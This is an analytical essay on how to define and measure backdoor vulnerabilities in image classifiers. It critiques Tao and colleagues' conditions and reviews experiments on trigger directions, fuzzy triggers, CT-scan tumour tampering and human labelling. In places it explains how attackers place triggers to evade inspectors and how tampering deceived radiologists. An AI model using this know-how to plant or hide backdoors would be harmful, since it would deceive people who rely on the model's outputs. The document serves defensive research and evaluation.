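The researchers try to answer this using each network's features, the 512 numbers that represent a picture just before the last layer. They average the features of clean images and of the same images with the original trigger, subtract the clean average from the triggered one, and scale the result to length 1. They call this the "backdoor direction". If there were only two features, with averages of (1, 2) for clean images and (4, 6) for triggered ones, the difference would be (3, 4) and the backdoor direction would be (0.6, 0.8).

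Their attack then adjusts each image to maximise

−(loss towards the target class) + β × (features · backdoor direction)

The second term multiplies each feature by the corresponding number in the direction and adds the results. In the example, features of (2, 1) would score 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Here a larger β puts more weight on following the backdoor direction.

The paper tested the direction by moving the features of 100 clean images along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. So the direction leads to the target class, as expected of the average effect of a successful trigger. The direction from the average clean image to a genuine image of the target class might do the same, but the paper does not compare the two.

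*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* defines the "backdoor region" inconsistently. It first describes the region as some part of the features that the model assigns to the target class, but later as all of them. The later definition cannot distinguish backdoor inputs from other inputs assigned to the target class, because it includes every successful targeted adversarial example and every correctly classified picture of that class.

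High alignment with the direction is weak evidence too, because the attack optimises for it. An ordinary targeted attack, without the second term, had comparable success and "similar alignment", although its alignment was consistently somewhat lower. The researchers conclude that both attacks reach the same large backdoor region, but the results would fit equally well if both attacks simply moved towards the target class.

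The researchers did not run the same attack on clean models as a control. They tested only the four original triggers on them, found success rates close to chance, and concluded that these models have no inherent backdoor region. But those results are weak evidence that other triggers would fail too.

When each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels out of 255, the ordinary targeted attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on the CIFAR-10 model with the white-square backdoor, but 22.3% on the model whose trigger the attacker computes for each image. Without the success rate on a clean model, we can't tell whether poisoning made the first model easier to attack or the second harder.

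The test therefore does not separate a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial weakness. The results are still useful to defenders because they show that suppressing one trigger leaves a model open to other attacks. The researchers say that the strongest evidence for their view would be a single alternative trigger that works across many inputs and models, but they leave this to future work. Sun and colleagues had already found patches that worked across many inputs and compared them with clean models, but they did not test the patches after a defence.

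### How exactly an attacker must copy the trigger

Uniformity concerns one trigger on many inputs, whereas *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies how many versions of a trigger work on the same input. It calls an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor a "fuzzy trigger". A backdoor with few fuzzy triggers has high exclusivity.

To measure exclusivity, they search for the working trigger that differs most from the original. Let δ_max be its L2 distance from the original, and δ_b the distance to the pattern in which every pixel value has moved to the far end of its range. For a trigger of N pixels with values between 0 and 1,

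exclusivity = 1 − (δ_max / δ_b)^√N

A score of 0% means that even the most extreme alteration still works. A backdoor can score high and still respond to inexact copies of its trigger, because the exponent makes the score rise quickly. For a grey patch of 6 by 6 pixels, the exponent is 6, so a backdoor that still responds to some alteration 80% as large as the maximum scores 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the alteration is half as large as the maximum, the score is 98%.

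Qiu and colleagues averaged the score over 100 images for each backdoor. An ordinary patch backdoor scored 0% on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, and 34% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Two attacks that compute a trigger for each image scored higher, at 6% to 23% on the first two datasets and 38% to 43% on the third. One reason Qiu and colleagues give is that a trigger tied to a particular image can vary less. Another, for one of the two attacks, is that its changes to the image are already very small.

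This measure has the same weakness as the backdoor direction. The search optimises the altered trigger against the model for each image, so it may find an adversarial patch that would have worked without a planted backdoor. The paper reports no score for a clean model. A low score also does not mean that every slightly damaged copy of the trigger works, because the search is for the most distant copy that works, even if closer ones fail.

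Backdoors are hard to count because triggers are fuzzy. A yellow square with one pixel slightly altered can still work as a trigger, but it is a different function g, so a model with one trigger usually has a great many. The definition of a backdoor vulnerability avoids this problem by requiring only that at least one trigger exists. But counting backdoors requires a rule for when two triggers are the same. Counting every distinct pattern would treat near-identical stickers as separate backdoors, while counting only target classes would treat a sticker and a colour filter as one backdoor if both produce the same label.

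## Human perception stability: the same label to a person, not invisibility

Functionality and exploitability put no limit on how much a trigger may change an image. Human perception stability, which Tao and colleagues call Definition 3.3, adds one. A trigger g has this property if

E[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] ≤ γ, for (x, y) from the data distribution

The human function f_h returns the label a person would give an image. The formula compares the label a person gives the image with the trigger, f_h(g(x)), to the label that person gives the original, f_h(x). L is again a classification loss, and γ (gamma) is a small non-negative threshold. With the zero-one loss, the average is the share of images whose human label changes. If a sticker leads people to relabel 2 signs in every 100, the average is 0.02.

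This comparison does not use the correct label y. If someone calls every whippet a greyhound, with or without a sticker, their perception is still stable.

Under Definition 3.4, a model f has a backdoor vulnerability if there is a trigger g such that f has good functionality, f is exploitable by g, and g has human perception stability. The stability formula does not include the model, so testers need to check only once that a trigger doesn't change the labels people assign, and can then try it on any number of models for the same task.

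### Images that fit none of the classes

The human function f_h in Tao and colleagues' definition assigns one of the model's classes to every image, but a real person can also say that an image shows none of them. Suppose the trigger is a sheet of patterned cardboard that covers the whole stop sign, and the classifier outputs "speed limit". The definition does not specify which class f_h assigns to the cardboard.

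*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving its idealised labeller a "garbage class" for images that nobody could label. With this class, the cardboard changes the human label from "stop" to "garbage", so the trigger fails the stability condition.

The human function also has to work on images unlike any in the ordinary data, because triggers produce such images. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states this requirement explicitly for its ground-truth classifier, which it interprets as how a person would classify. A picture of a panda with a computed perturbation is not a regular photograph, but people still recognise the panda.

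The composite attack is a harder case. It replaces half of an image with half of an image from another class, such as half a dog with half a cat. In one planted version, an aeroplane in a picture of a car makes the model answer "cat". The model is plainly wrong, since nobody would see a cat. But Definition 3.3 also requires that people still answer "car", and some might answer "aeroplane" or refuse to choose.

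Tao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their definition easily covers this attack. When they searched untampered CIFAR-10 models for composite triggers, the average success rate was 99.95%. They found this unsurprising, because adding half an image from another class is very likely to flip the classification. Adding that much may well change the label a person gives, too. They accepted a trigger as valid if it was no larger than the planted one, so their result does not show how people would label these images.

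### Noticing a change and changing a label

Whether people notice a change and whether they change their label are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | People keep the original label | People give a different label |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the change | A yellow square on a stop sign | A pineapple in place of a goldfinch |
| People do not notice the change | A faint pattern that viewers cannot pick out | A realistic tumour added to a lung scan |

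Definition 3.3 allows both changes in the left column and excludes both in the right column. A rule requiring that people not notice the trigger would instead allow the bottom row and exclude the top one.

The faint pattern comes from *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026). The researchers showed groups of five images to 20 people who had already learned what triggers typically look like, and asked them to find the one image in each group that contained a trigger. There were 200 groups for each set of images. The participants did no better than guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time.

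This experiment measured only whether participants noticed the trigger, because nobody asked them what the pictures showed. If the five pictures showed a mixture of subjects, participants might also have missed a trigger that neatly replaced a cat with a dog. It is reasonable to assume, though, that a faint pattern would not change the label people give a picture.

The tumour comes from *CT-GAN* (2019), a study of tampering with medical scans. The attack cuts a small cube out of a three-dimensional lung scan, and a neural network fills in the middle with either a tumour or healthy tissue. The attack then adds matching noise and pastes the cube back. Three radiologists examined 80 complete scans without knowing about the tampering.

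On the untouched scans, all three correctly cleared the 10 healthy patients and found cancer in 9, 10 and 10 of the 10 patients who had it. Of the 30 healthy patients whose scans now contained fake tumours, they diagnosed 29, 30 and 30 with cancer. Of the 30 cancer patients whose tumours the program had removed, they declared 28, 27 and 26 healthy. The only oddity any of them reported was some noise near one removal.

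The researchers also tested a cancer-screening program that had won a million-dollar competition. It correctly diagnosed all 20 patients whose scans were unaltered and found cancer in all 30 patients with fake tumours. If "add a tumour" is the trigger, "healthy" is the victim class and "cancer" is the target class, the program has good functionality, the trigger works every time, and almost nobody notices it. If the third condition required the trigger to go unnoticed, the program would have a backdoor.

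But the program read the altered scans just as the radiologists did, so the fault lies in the hospital's handling of its scans. Definition 3.3 gives the right result, because the trigger changes the human label almost every time.

Noticing a manipulation can also affect the label a person gives. In a further trial of 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack, and the success rate of fake tumours fell from about 99% to 70%. A doctor who recognises a tumour as fake can discount it, so the value of f_h can depend on what the person knows. This matters when testers measure it.

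### When stability is the weaker condition

Tao and colleagues describe perception stability as weaker than imperceptibility, meaning that every imperceptible change is stable but some stable changes are perceptible. The scans seem to contradict this, since the radiologists changed their diagnoses without perceiving the tampering. They seem to do so because "imperceptible" has two meanings, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

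An indistinguishable change is one that a person cannot detect even by comparing the new input with the original. A non-suspicious input only has to look real, and it may have no original. The scans with fake tumours were non-suspicious, but a radiologist could have seen the added tumour by comparing the scan with the original.

Tao and colleagues are right that an indistinguishable change is also stable, because a person who reliably gave the two images different labels could use those labels to tell them apart. Being non-suspicious and being stable, however, do not imply each other. A yellow square may look suspicious without changing the label a person gives, and a fake tumour changes that label even though it looks genuine.

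A small change can also be unstable, meaning that it alters the label people give. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. When they asked people to label 100 digits that had been altered automatically, with as few pixels changed as possible, people gave 55% of them a different label. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) later reported that an algorithm from earlier work of this kind did not determine the new labels correctly, and used human labels instead.

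Small changes to photographs of objects can also change the labels people give them. Gaziv and Lee (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks trained to resist adversarial examples to design small-norm changes. These strongly altered which category people reported, and could steer them towards a category chosen in advance. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks left people's answers highly stable.

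### Two other ways to write the condition

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, had already given a condition close to Definition 3.3. They study classifiers with two classes and assume a true labeller, h\*, that gives the correct label for every input. Their term for a trigger is a patch function, and they say that it need not be imperceptible but should not change the true label. A patch function is fully consistent if

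h\*(patch(x)) = h\*(x), for every possible input x

It is 1 − β consistent if this equation holds with probability 1 − β for inputs from the data distribution. Even with β = 0, this is the less strict requirement, because the patch may still change the labels of inputs that never occur.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and its true label is the sign of the first number. Adding 1,000 to the second number never changes the label, so this patch is fully consistent despite its size. Now suppose that in real data the first number is always either at least 2 or at most −2. Subtracting 1 from it never changes the label of a real input, so this patch is 1-consistent. It is not fully consistent, because it would turn (0.5, 0) into (−0.5, 0) and change its label. Subtracting 3 would change the labels of some real inputs, although 3 is far less than 1,000.

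Manoj and Blum set β to 0 for the rest of their paper, where they study when a learner has the capacity to memorise a backdoor. They count the attack's successes only on inputs whose true label is not the target. Their condition and Definition 3.3 both require the label to stay the same when the trigger is added. The main difference is that h\* is always right, whereas f_h can make mistakes.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, use three quantities that they call risks. C(x) is the model's label for x, x' is the image with the trigger, and S(y) is the label the attacker wants for images of class y:

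- standard risk, R_s: the probability that C(x) ≠ y;
- backdoor risk, R_b: the probability that C(x') ≠ S(y);
- perceivable risk, R_p: the average of D(x'), where D is 1 if a human or a machine can detect x' as malicious, and 0 otherwise.

With the zero-one loss, standard risk corresponds to functionality and backdoor risk corresponds to exploitability. Perceivable risk has no counterpart in the definition by Tao and colleagues. It is also not purely a measure of human perception, because a machine may detect a pattern that no person can see.

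Li and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons part of a training set and tries to minimise

R_s(clean part) + λ₁ · R_b(poisoned part) + λ₂ · R_p(poisoned part)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how much the attacker cares about success and about avoiding detection, respectively. When λ₂ = 0, the attacker does not care about detection, and the formula can describe the yellow square. An attack with a visible trigger therefore still counts as a backdoor attack in this framework, though it is riskier for the attacker.

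At the other extreme, an infinite λ₂ forces the attacker to keep D at 0. The survey uses this to describe attacks that limit the size of the change, but its example reverses the inequality. It sets D to 1 when the distance between x' and x is at most ε, which would force the attacker to make large changes. D should be 1 when the distance is greater than ε.

None of the three risks requires the input to keep its true label. Replacing every stop sign image with a real photograph of a speed-limit sign changes the prediction of any accurate model, and it also has a low perceivable risk because nothing about the photograph looks malicious. This matters little in a survey of planted backdoors, where tampering is assumed, but it means the three risks cannot be used to test whether a model of unknown history has a backdoor.

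In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues use an honestly trained model as the standard of comparison, where the others use a person or a true labeller. Their formal condition requires the backdoored model's output to differ from the honest model's on every input with the trigger. This excludes the replacement photograph, because both models would classify it as a speed-limit sign. It also excludes every weakness that honest training produces. The patch that Tao and colleagues found on the untampered VGG16 network would not count as a backdoor, because that network is itself the honest model and there is no difference in output. A definition that covers natural backdoors needs a standard outside the model's own training, and the human label provides one.

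### Who looks at the inputs

The choice between the two conditions depends on what the people around the system do. Perceivable risk suits threats where someone inspects the images and will act on anything odd. For a planted backdoor, that is often the person who checks samples of the training data.

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker might get visible triggers past such a person. One of the paper's training images shows a chihuahua with a tennis ball, falsely labelled as an Abyssinian, a breed of cat. The ball is easy to see, but it looks like part of the scene. Whether an object looks innocent depends on the images around it. A bird is unremarkable in a class that mostly shows the sky, but not in one that mostly shows underwater scenes. Xiang and colleagues placed their objects by hand, which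 they describe as laborious.

Even a perfectly hidden trigger may not deceive an inspector who compares images with their labels. As Li and colleagues point out, the image still looks mislabelled unless the attacker uses a clean-label attack. For example, an inspector might miss the ball that serves as the trigger but notice that a dog is labelled as a cat.

This inspector has nothing to find when a backdoor is natural, because nobody has tampered with the training data. Only people who see the inputs while the model is in use could notice a trigger. In a self-driving car there may be no such person, and passengers who do see a sticker on a stop sign have no reason to connect it with the car's behaviour.

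In some attacks, people see the change and do not mind. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers notice at once but put up with it because they can still watch the fight. The streamer therefore has to preserve the content but does not have to hide the change from them.

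Gilmer and colleagues also consider sounds that trigger commands on a voice assistant but seem innocuous to anyone in the room. The attacker needs to avoid suspicion, but the listener has no original recording to compare the sound with. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real-world case in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from an original.

The label condition is therefore the better choice for defining a weakness in a model. Noticeability affects how easily an attacker can use the weakness, and Tao and colleagues treat it partly this way. In their preprint, they call a model more vulnerable if its trigger is smaller, on the grounds that people are less likely to notice it.

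### How often the model and people must disagree

Together, the conditions guarantee that a model with a backdoor disagrees with people on most triggered inputs. The proof needs three shares, all measured on inputs of the victim class:

- τ' is the share on which the trigger fails to produce the target label;
- γ' is the share on which the trigger changes the human label;
- ε is the share that people mislabel even without the trigger.

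When none of these failures occurs on an input, the model assigns the triggered image to the target class, y_t. A person gives the triggered image the same label as the original, which is the correct label, y_v. The victim and target classes are different, so the model and the person disagree.

At least one of the failures occurs on at most τ' + γ' + ε of the inputs, with equality when they never fall on the same image. Hence

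share of triggered inputs with disagreement ≥ 1 − τ' − γ' − ε

Suppose the trigger fails on 10% of stop signs and changes the label people give on 5%, and people misread 5% even without it. The model and people then disagree on at least 80% of the triggered signs. If both 5% groups fall entirely within the 10% where the trigger fails, that minimum rises to 90%.

The share of genuine successes, where the model gives the target label and a person gives the correct one, is also at least 80%. The plain success rate of 90% also counts any image that the trigger has turned into a real member of the target class.

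A model that always agrees with people therefore has no backdoor, provided the three shares are small. A backdoor would require at least 80% disagreement, and this model has none. The model must also agree with people on triggered images, which an ordinary accuracy test does not include.

Research on adversarial examples has a close parallel. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, which for images is human vision, gives the same label before and after. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a similar condition and notes that the true labeller therefore has no adversarial perturbations.

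The proviso about human mistakes matters because Definitions 3.1 to 3.3 do not limit ε. Suppose people make the same mistake as the classifier in the earlier example and call every whippet a greyhound. The classifier then agrees with people perfectly, but it still formally has a backdoor vulnerability, with a trigger that changes nothing. Here ε is 1, so the inequality does not guarantee any disagreement between the classifier and people.

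### A flaw in the averaging

Definition 3.2 averages over the victim class, but Definition 3.3 averages over the whole data distribution. Because of this mismatch, the definitions allow replacements that the stability condition should exclude.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and a function g replaces every image of the victim class with a photograph of the target class and leaves all other images unchanged. People's labels change on every victim image, but these make up only 0.1% of all images, so the average zero-one loss is 0.001. Cross-entropy helps little, because even if the human function gives the original class a probability of one in a million after the swap, the average loss is only 0.001 × 13.8, or about 0.014.

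With γ = 0.02, g therefore has human perception stability. Any accurate classifier is also exploitable by such a swap, so under the formal definition every accurate classifier for this task has a backdoor vulnerability. With ten equally common classes, the same swap changes 10% of human labels, so it is stable only if γ is at least 0.1.

The remedy is to average over the class under attack:

E[L(f_h(g(x)), f_h(x))] ≤ γ, for x from the victim class y_v

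The swap now has an average zero-one loss of 1, so it fails for any small γ. The inequality about disagreement also needs this version, because γ' is a share of the victim class. Tao and colleagues already average over victim images when they search for label-specific triggers, but there they limit the size of the change instead of using a human function.

Manoj and Blum largely avoid the flaw. If a class makes up a share p of the data and a patch changes the label of a share β of all inputs, it can change the labels of at most β / p of that class. They assume that each of their two classes makes up at least 1/50 of the data, so a β of 0.001 would allow changes to at most 5% of a class. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the same β would allow changes to an entire class. When they set β to 0, the patch changes no labels.

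The remedy does not rule out another kind of replacement. Suppose the classifier confidently misclassifies one photograph of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and g returns this photograph in place of every stop sign. The model labels each replacement "speed limit", while people still label it "stop", so all the conditions hold. A single confident mistake is therefore enough to give an otherwise accurate model a backdoor vulnerability.

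This could be a real attack on a road, since someone could paste a poster of the misread sign over other stop signs. But g keeps only the original image's class. Gilmer and colleagues' stricter category of content-preserving changes requires that a picture of a particular person still clearly show that person. The pirate streamer must meet this condition, because viewers who paid to see one boxing match would not accept another.

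## Whose perception: turning the human function into a measurement

Tao and colleagues call a definition based on the human function "not practical" because no such function is available, so they limit how much the trigger can change an image instead. Their objection is convincing for the search, which tries too many triggers for people to label images for each one. But once the search has produced a trigger, people can label a few hundred images that contain it. The result depends on who they are, how long they look, what screen they use, whether they also see the original images, which labels they can choose, and how the tester handles disagreements.

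### Setting up the test

Most people don't know many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) give the example of the Chesapeake Bay retriever in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They merged some of the classes into six familiar ones (dog, cat, spider, snake, broccoli and cabbage), and Gaziv and Lee used nine types of animal. Merging makes the task possible but hides label changes within a merged class. If a trigger makes a whippet look like a greyhound, people answer "dog" both times.

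Both experiments used a forced choice, meaning people had to pick one of the labels offered even if none seemed right. With ten labels, someone who cannot recognise anything will still pick the correct one 10% of the time by guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore describes a test with ten labels and a "Cannot tell" button. In a backdoor test, this button would also let people report that the trigger has ruined the picture.

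The choice of labels can determine what an experiment finds. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines would give adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. It attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of labels. When the experiments controlled for the available labels and other design details, agreement fell to near chance.

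Viewing conditions vary just as much. Elsayed and colleagues seated people 61 cm from a monitor in a dimmed room and showed each image for about a fifteenth of a second. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), 40 people from a university classified ambiguous pictures, such as one that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, on their own devices, including phones. A faint overlay that is visible on a large monitor may disappear on a phone. The sensible choice is to copy the conditions in which people would otherwise do the classification themselves, which for traffic signs means a brief look from some distance.

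A tester must also decide whether to show people the original image. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), 30 people judged 800 pairs of images, each an object and an altered version of it, and rated whether both could have the same made-up name. This tests labelling, but showing the original reveals what the altered object used to be. Definition 3.3 compares two labels, so people should see the two images separately. If the same person labels both, the first answer may influence the second, but if different people label them, ordinary disagreement can be mistaken for an effect of the trigger.

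### Many labels for one image

How much people disagree depends on the image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected labels for all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They recruited 2,571 people online and asked each to sort 200 images into the ten classes, quickly and accurately but with no time limit. After every 20 trials they showed an obvious image as an attention check, and they removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each label for each image.

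People mostly agree on these images, although each is only 32 by 32 pixels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image a score that is low when people agree on the original label, and more than 80% score below 0.1. The rest are a problem for a backdoor test, because the images that accurate models get wrong tend to be ones people are unsure about.

Much greater disagreement is possible. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that neural networks found ambiguous, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They kept 116,715 judgements of 19,943 images by 246 people, or about six per image, and people's answers varied on more than half of the images. They then trained networks to predict people's answers and adjusted a copy for each participant. The adjusted copies were about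 5 percentage points more accurate on average, and predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people. This suggests that the disagreement was not just carelessness and that, to some extent, each of these people has a different human function.

Definition 3.3 can allow for this by using shares of people instead of single labels. Let h(k | x) be the share of people, from a stated population and under stated viewing conditions, who give image x the label k. The condition, averaged over the victim class, becomes

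E[½ Σₖ |h(k | g(x)) − h(k | x)|] ≤ γ, for x from the victim class y_v

The sum covers every label on offer, including "cannot tell". Suppose 100 people label a stop sign and the same 100 later label it with a sticker:

| Label | Without sticker | With sticker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Cannot tell | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The differences add up to 10 people, or a share of 0.10. Half of that is 0.05, so at least 5 of the 100 people must have changed their answer. If everyone always agreed, the distance for each image would be 0 or 1, and the condition would be the same as the version with single labels and the zero-one loss.

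Cross-entropy, the loss Tao and colleagues suggest, does not work here. The cross-entropy of the 95/2/3 split with itself is about 0.23, so a trigger that changes nothing would fail for γ = 0.1. Comparing only the most common label also works poorly, because the share of people who answer "stop" could fall from 95% to 51% without changing that label.

The new formula can also miss changes. If half the viewers see a cat and half see a dog, and a trigger makes everyone switch, the share of each label stays the same. Only a test in which the same people label both versions would reveal this. They would also need to see some originals twice, because people don't always give the same image the same label.

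Chance creates the opposite error, making a trigger seem to change human perception when it doesn't. Suppose 90% of people would label an image "cat" and 10% "dog". If two groups of 50 label that same image, their shares will differ by about 5 percentage points on average. A tester can estimate this difference by having two groups label the original images, and count only the difference beyond it as an effect of the trigger.

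### When small changes alter human judgements

Tao and colleagues' substitute for the human function treats small enough changes as harmless. Three experiments tested whether small changes computed with neural networks affect people.

Elsayed and colleagues computed a separate change for each image, designed to make ten neural networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They gave each network an initial layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. No pixel value changed by more than 32 levels out of 255, which is enough to notice on a monitor. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the change upside down before adding it to the image.

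People made more mistakes with the computed change than with the control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that fit neither label, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and asked "cat or dog?" People chose the targeted label more than half the time, so the change did more than make the pictures harder to see.

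Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the changes fool people who have little time to look, but generally not people with unlimited time. Their evidence about unlimited viewing was thin. They invited readers to look at the printed examples, and asked 13 people by email about a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog test with no time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% with the computed change and 8.9% with the control. They suggest that the change may have covered up important parts of some animals. That explanation matters for understanding human vision but not for measuring human perception stability, which depends only on whether the label changes. The difference of 4.6 points is well above a γ of 0.01.

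The main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and asked a different question. Just under 400 people took part in each of three experiments, with no time limit. They saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. In one experiment, one version was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With changes of only 2 levels, people made the intended choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to compute the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

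This is good evidence that people are slightly sensitive to changes that look like noise, but it doesn't show that their labels change. People made relatively few mistakes when classifying a single altered image, even at 16 levels. Changes this small therefore look safe under Definition 3.3, though they have some effect.

The results of Gaziv and Lee are much harder to reconcile with a simple size limit. Gaziv and Lee showed 119 people online altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and offered nine labels. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. When a network trained to resist adversarial examples guided the changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes were aimed at a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.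 Changes of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short viewing time doesn't explain the results.

Changes with similar L2 norms can be very different. A change with a norm of 30, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters every value by about 20 levels out of 255. Turning a black square of 22 by 22 pixels white has a larger norm, about 38, yet few people would relabel a photograph because of a white square that covers 1% of it.

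Changes found by attacking an ordinary network are unlikely to alter human labels at these sizes. Attacking a hardened network, however, may produce a picture that people also see as the target class, in which case the network has made no mistake. Testers should therefore check human labels most carefully when they search hardened models for backdoors.

A more recent experiment suggests that hardened networks are not good enough to replace people in such a check, even though they can predict which changes will affect people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two hardened ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, choosing between the two networks' labels and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.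 Each picture received ten judgements.

The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to set them against another network, which is no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. These four networks could be expected to do badly, because Reznik and colleagues designed the pictures to expose differences. But 17 other hardened networks, which played no part in making the pictures, agreed with people only 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so these networks cannot stand in for the human function on difficult images.

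The 81.3% figure is also a reason for testers not to compare one person's label for the original image with another person's label for the triggered one. On pictures like these, the labels would differ 18.7% of the time even if the trigger did nothing.

### Testing whether people notice a trigger

Researchers who design backdoor attacks often test their triggers on people, but they usually ask whether the image looks altered. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) ran an early test of this kind for a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture. They mixed 25 images of German traffic signs with an altered copy of each. Forty people, who had first learned how the attack works, judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test for four older types of trigger.

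People gave the wrong answer for 38.6% of the warped signs and 17.4% of the genuine ones. Nguyen and Tran note that 38.6% is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. That comparison is misleading because it ignores the error rate on genuine signs. Someone who distrusts everything will catch most altered images but also reject many genuine ones.

Psychologists combine them in the sensitivity index, d′ ("d prime"):

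d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered images that people call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine images that they call altered. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. People who cannot tell the images apart have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero no matter how often they call images altered.

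For the warped signs, the hit rate is 100% − 38.6% = 61.4% and the false-alarm rate is 17.4%. This gives d′ = 0.29 − (−0.94) = 1.23. The same calculation for all five triggers gives:

| Trigger | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.91 |
| Blended overlay | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.47 |
| Stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.87 |
| Reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.12 |
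| Warp | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.23 |

The warp is much harder to spot than the others, as Nguyen and Tran concluded, but it isn't invisible. If people saw a genuine and a warped sign side by side and had to pick the warped one, the usual model behind d′ predicts that, with a d′ of 1.23, they would be right about 81% of the time. This forced choice avoids most of the problem of suspicious viewers, because everyone has to pick exactly one image.

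Later papers used several versions of these tests. For *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw an original and its poisoned copy side by side and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. The volunteers also had to pick the malicious image in each pair. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that people misjudged its trigger 49.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for an older attack, though slight colour changes could still reveal it.

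Individual viewers can differ a great deal. *CAT* (2024) tested an attack on models that first describe an image as a list of concepts. Three computer-vision experts examined 30 attacked and 30 clean samples, looking at the concepts rather than the images. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacked samples they caught with the share of their alarms that were correct, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Even the best score is not evidence of skill, because an expert who called all 60 samples attacked would score 0.667.

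No participant in these tests had to say what the pictures showed, so the results are at most indirect evidence about human perception stability. For example, people spotted 91.3% of the signs with a small patch, but they would probably still have read almost all of them correctly.

### How many judgements are enough

A labelling test can support a small γ only if it is large enough. Suppose the trigger changes the label in a share r of all judgements. If the judgements are independent, the probability of seeing no change in n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate r with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

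(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the condition is roughly n × r ≥ 3. This means that n judgements without a change support a rate below about 3/n.

| γ | Judgements needed if no label changes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

If one label in 299 changes, the result no longer holds for γ = 0.01, and the tester would need about 470 judgements with only that one change.

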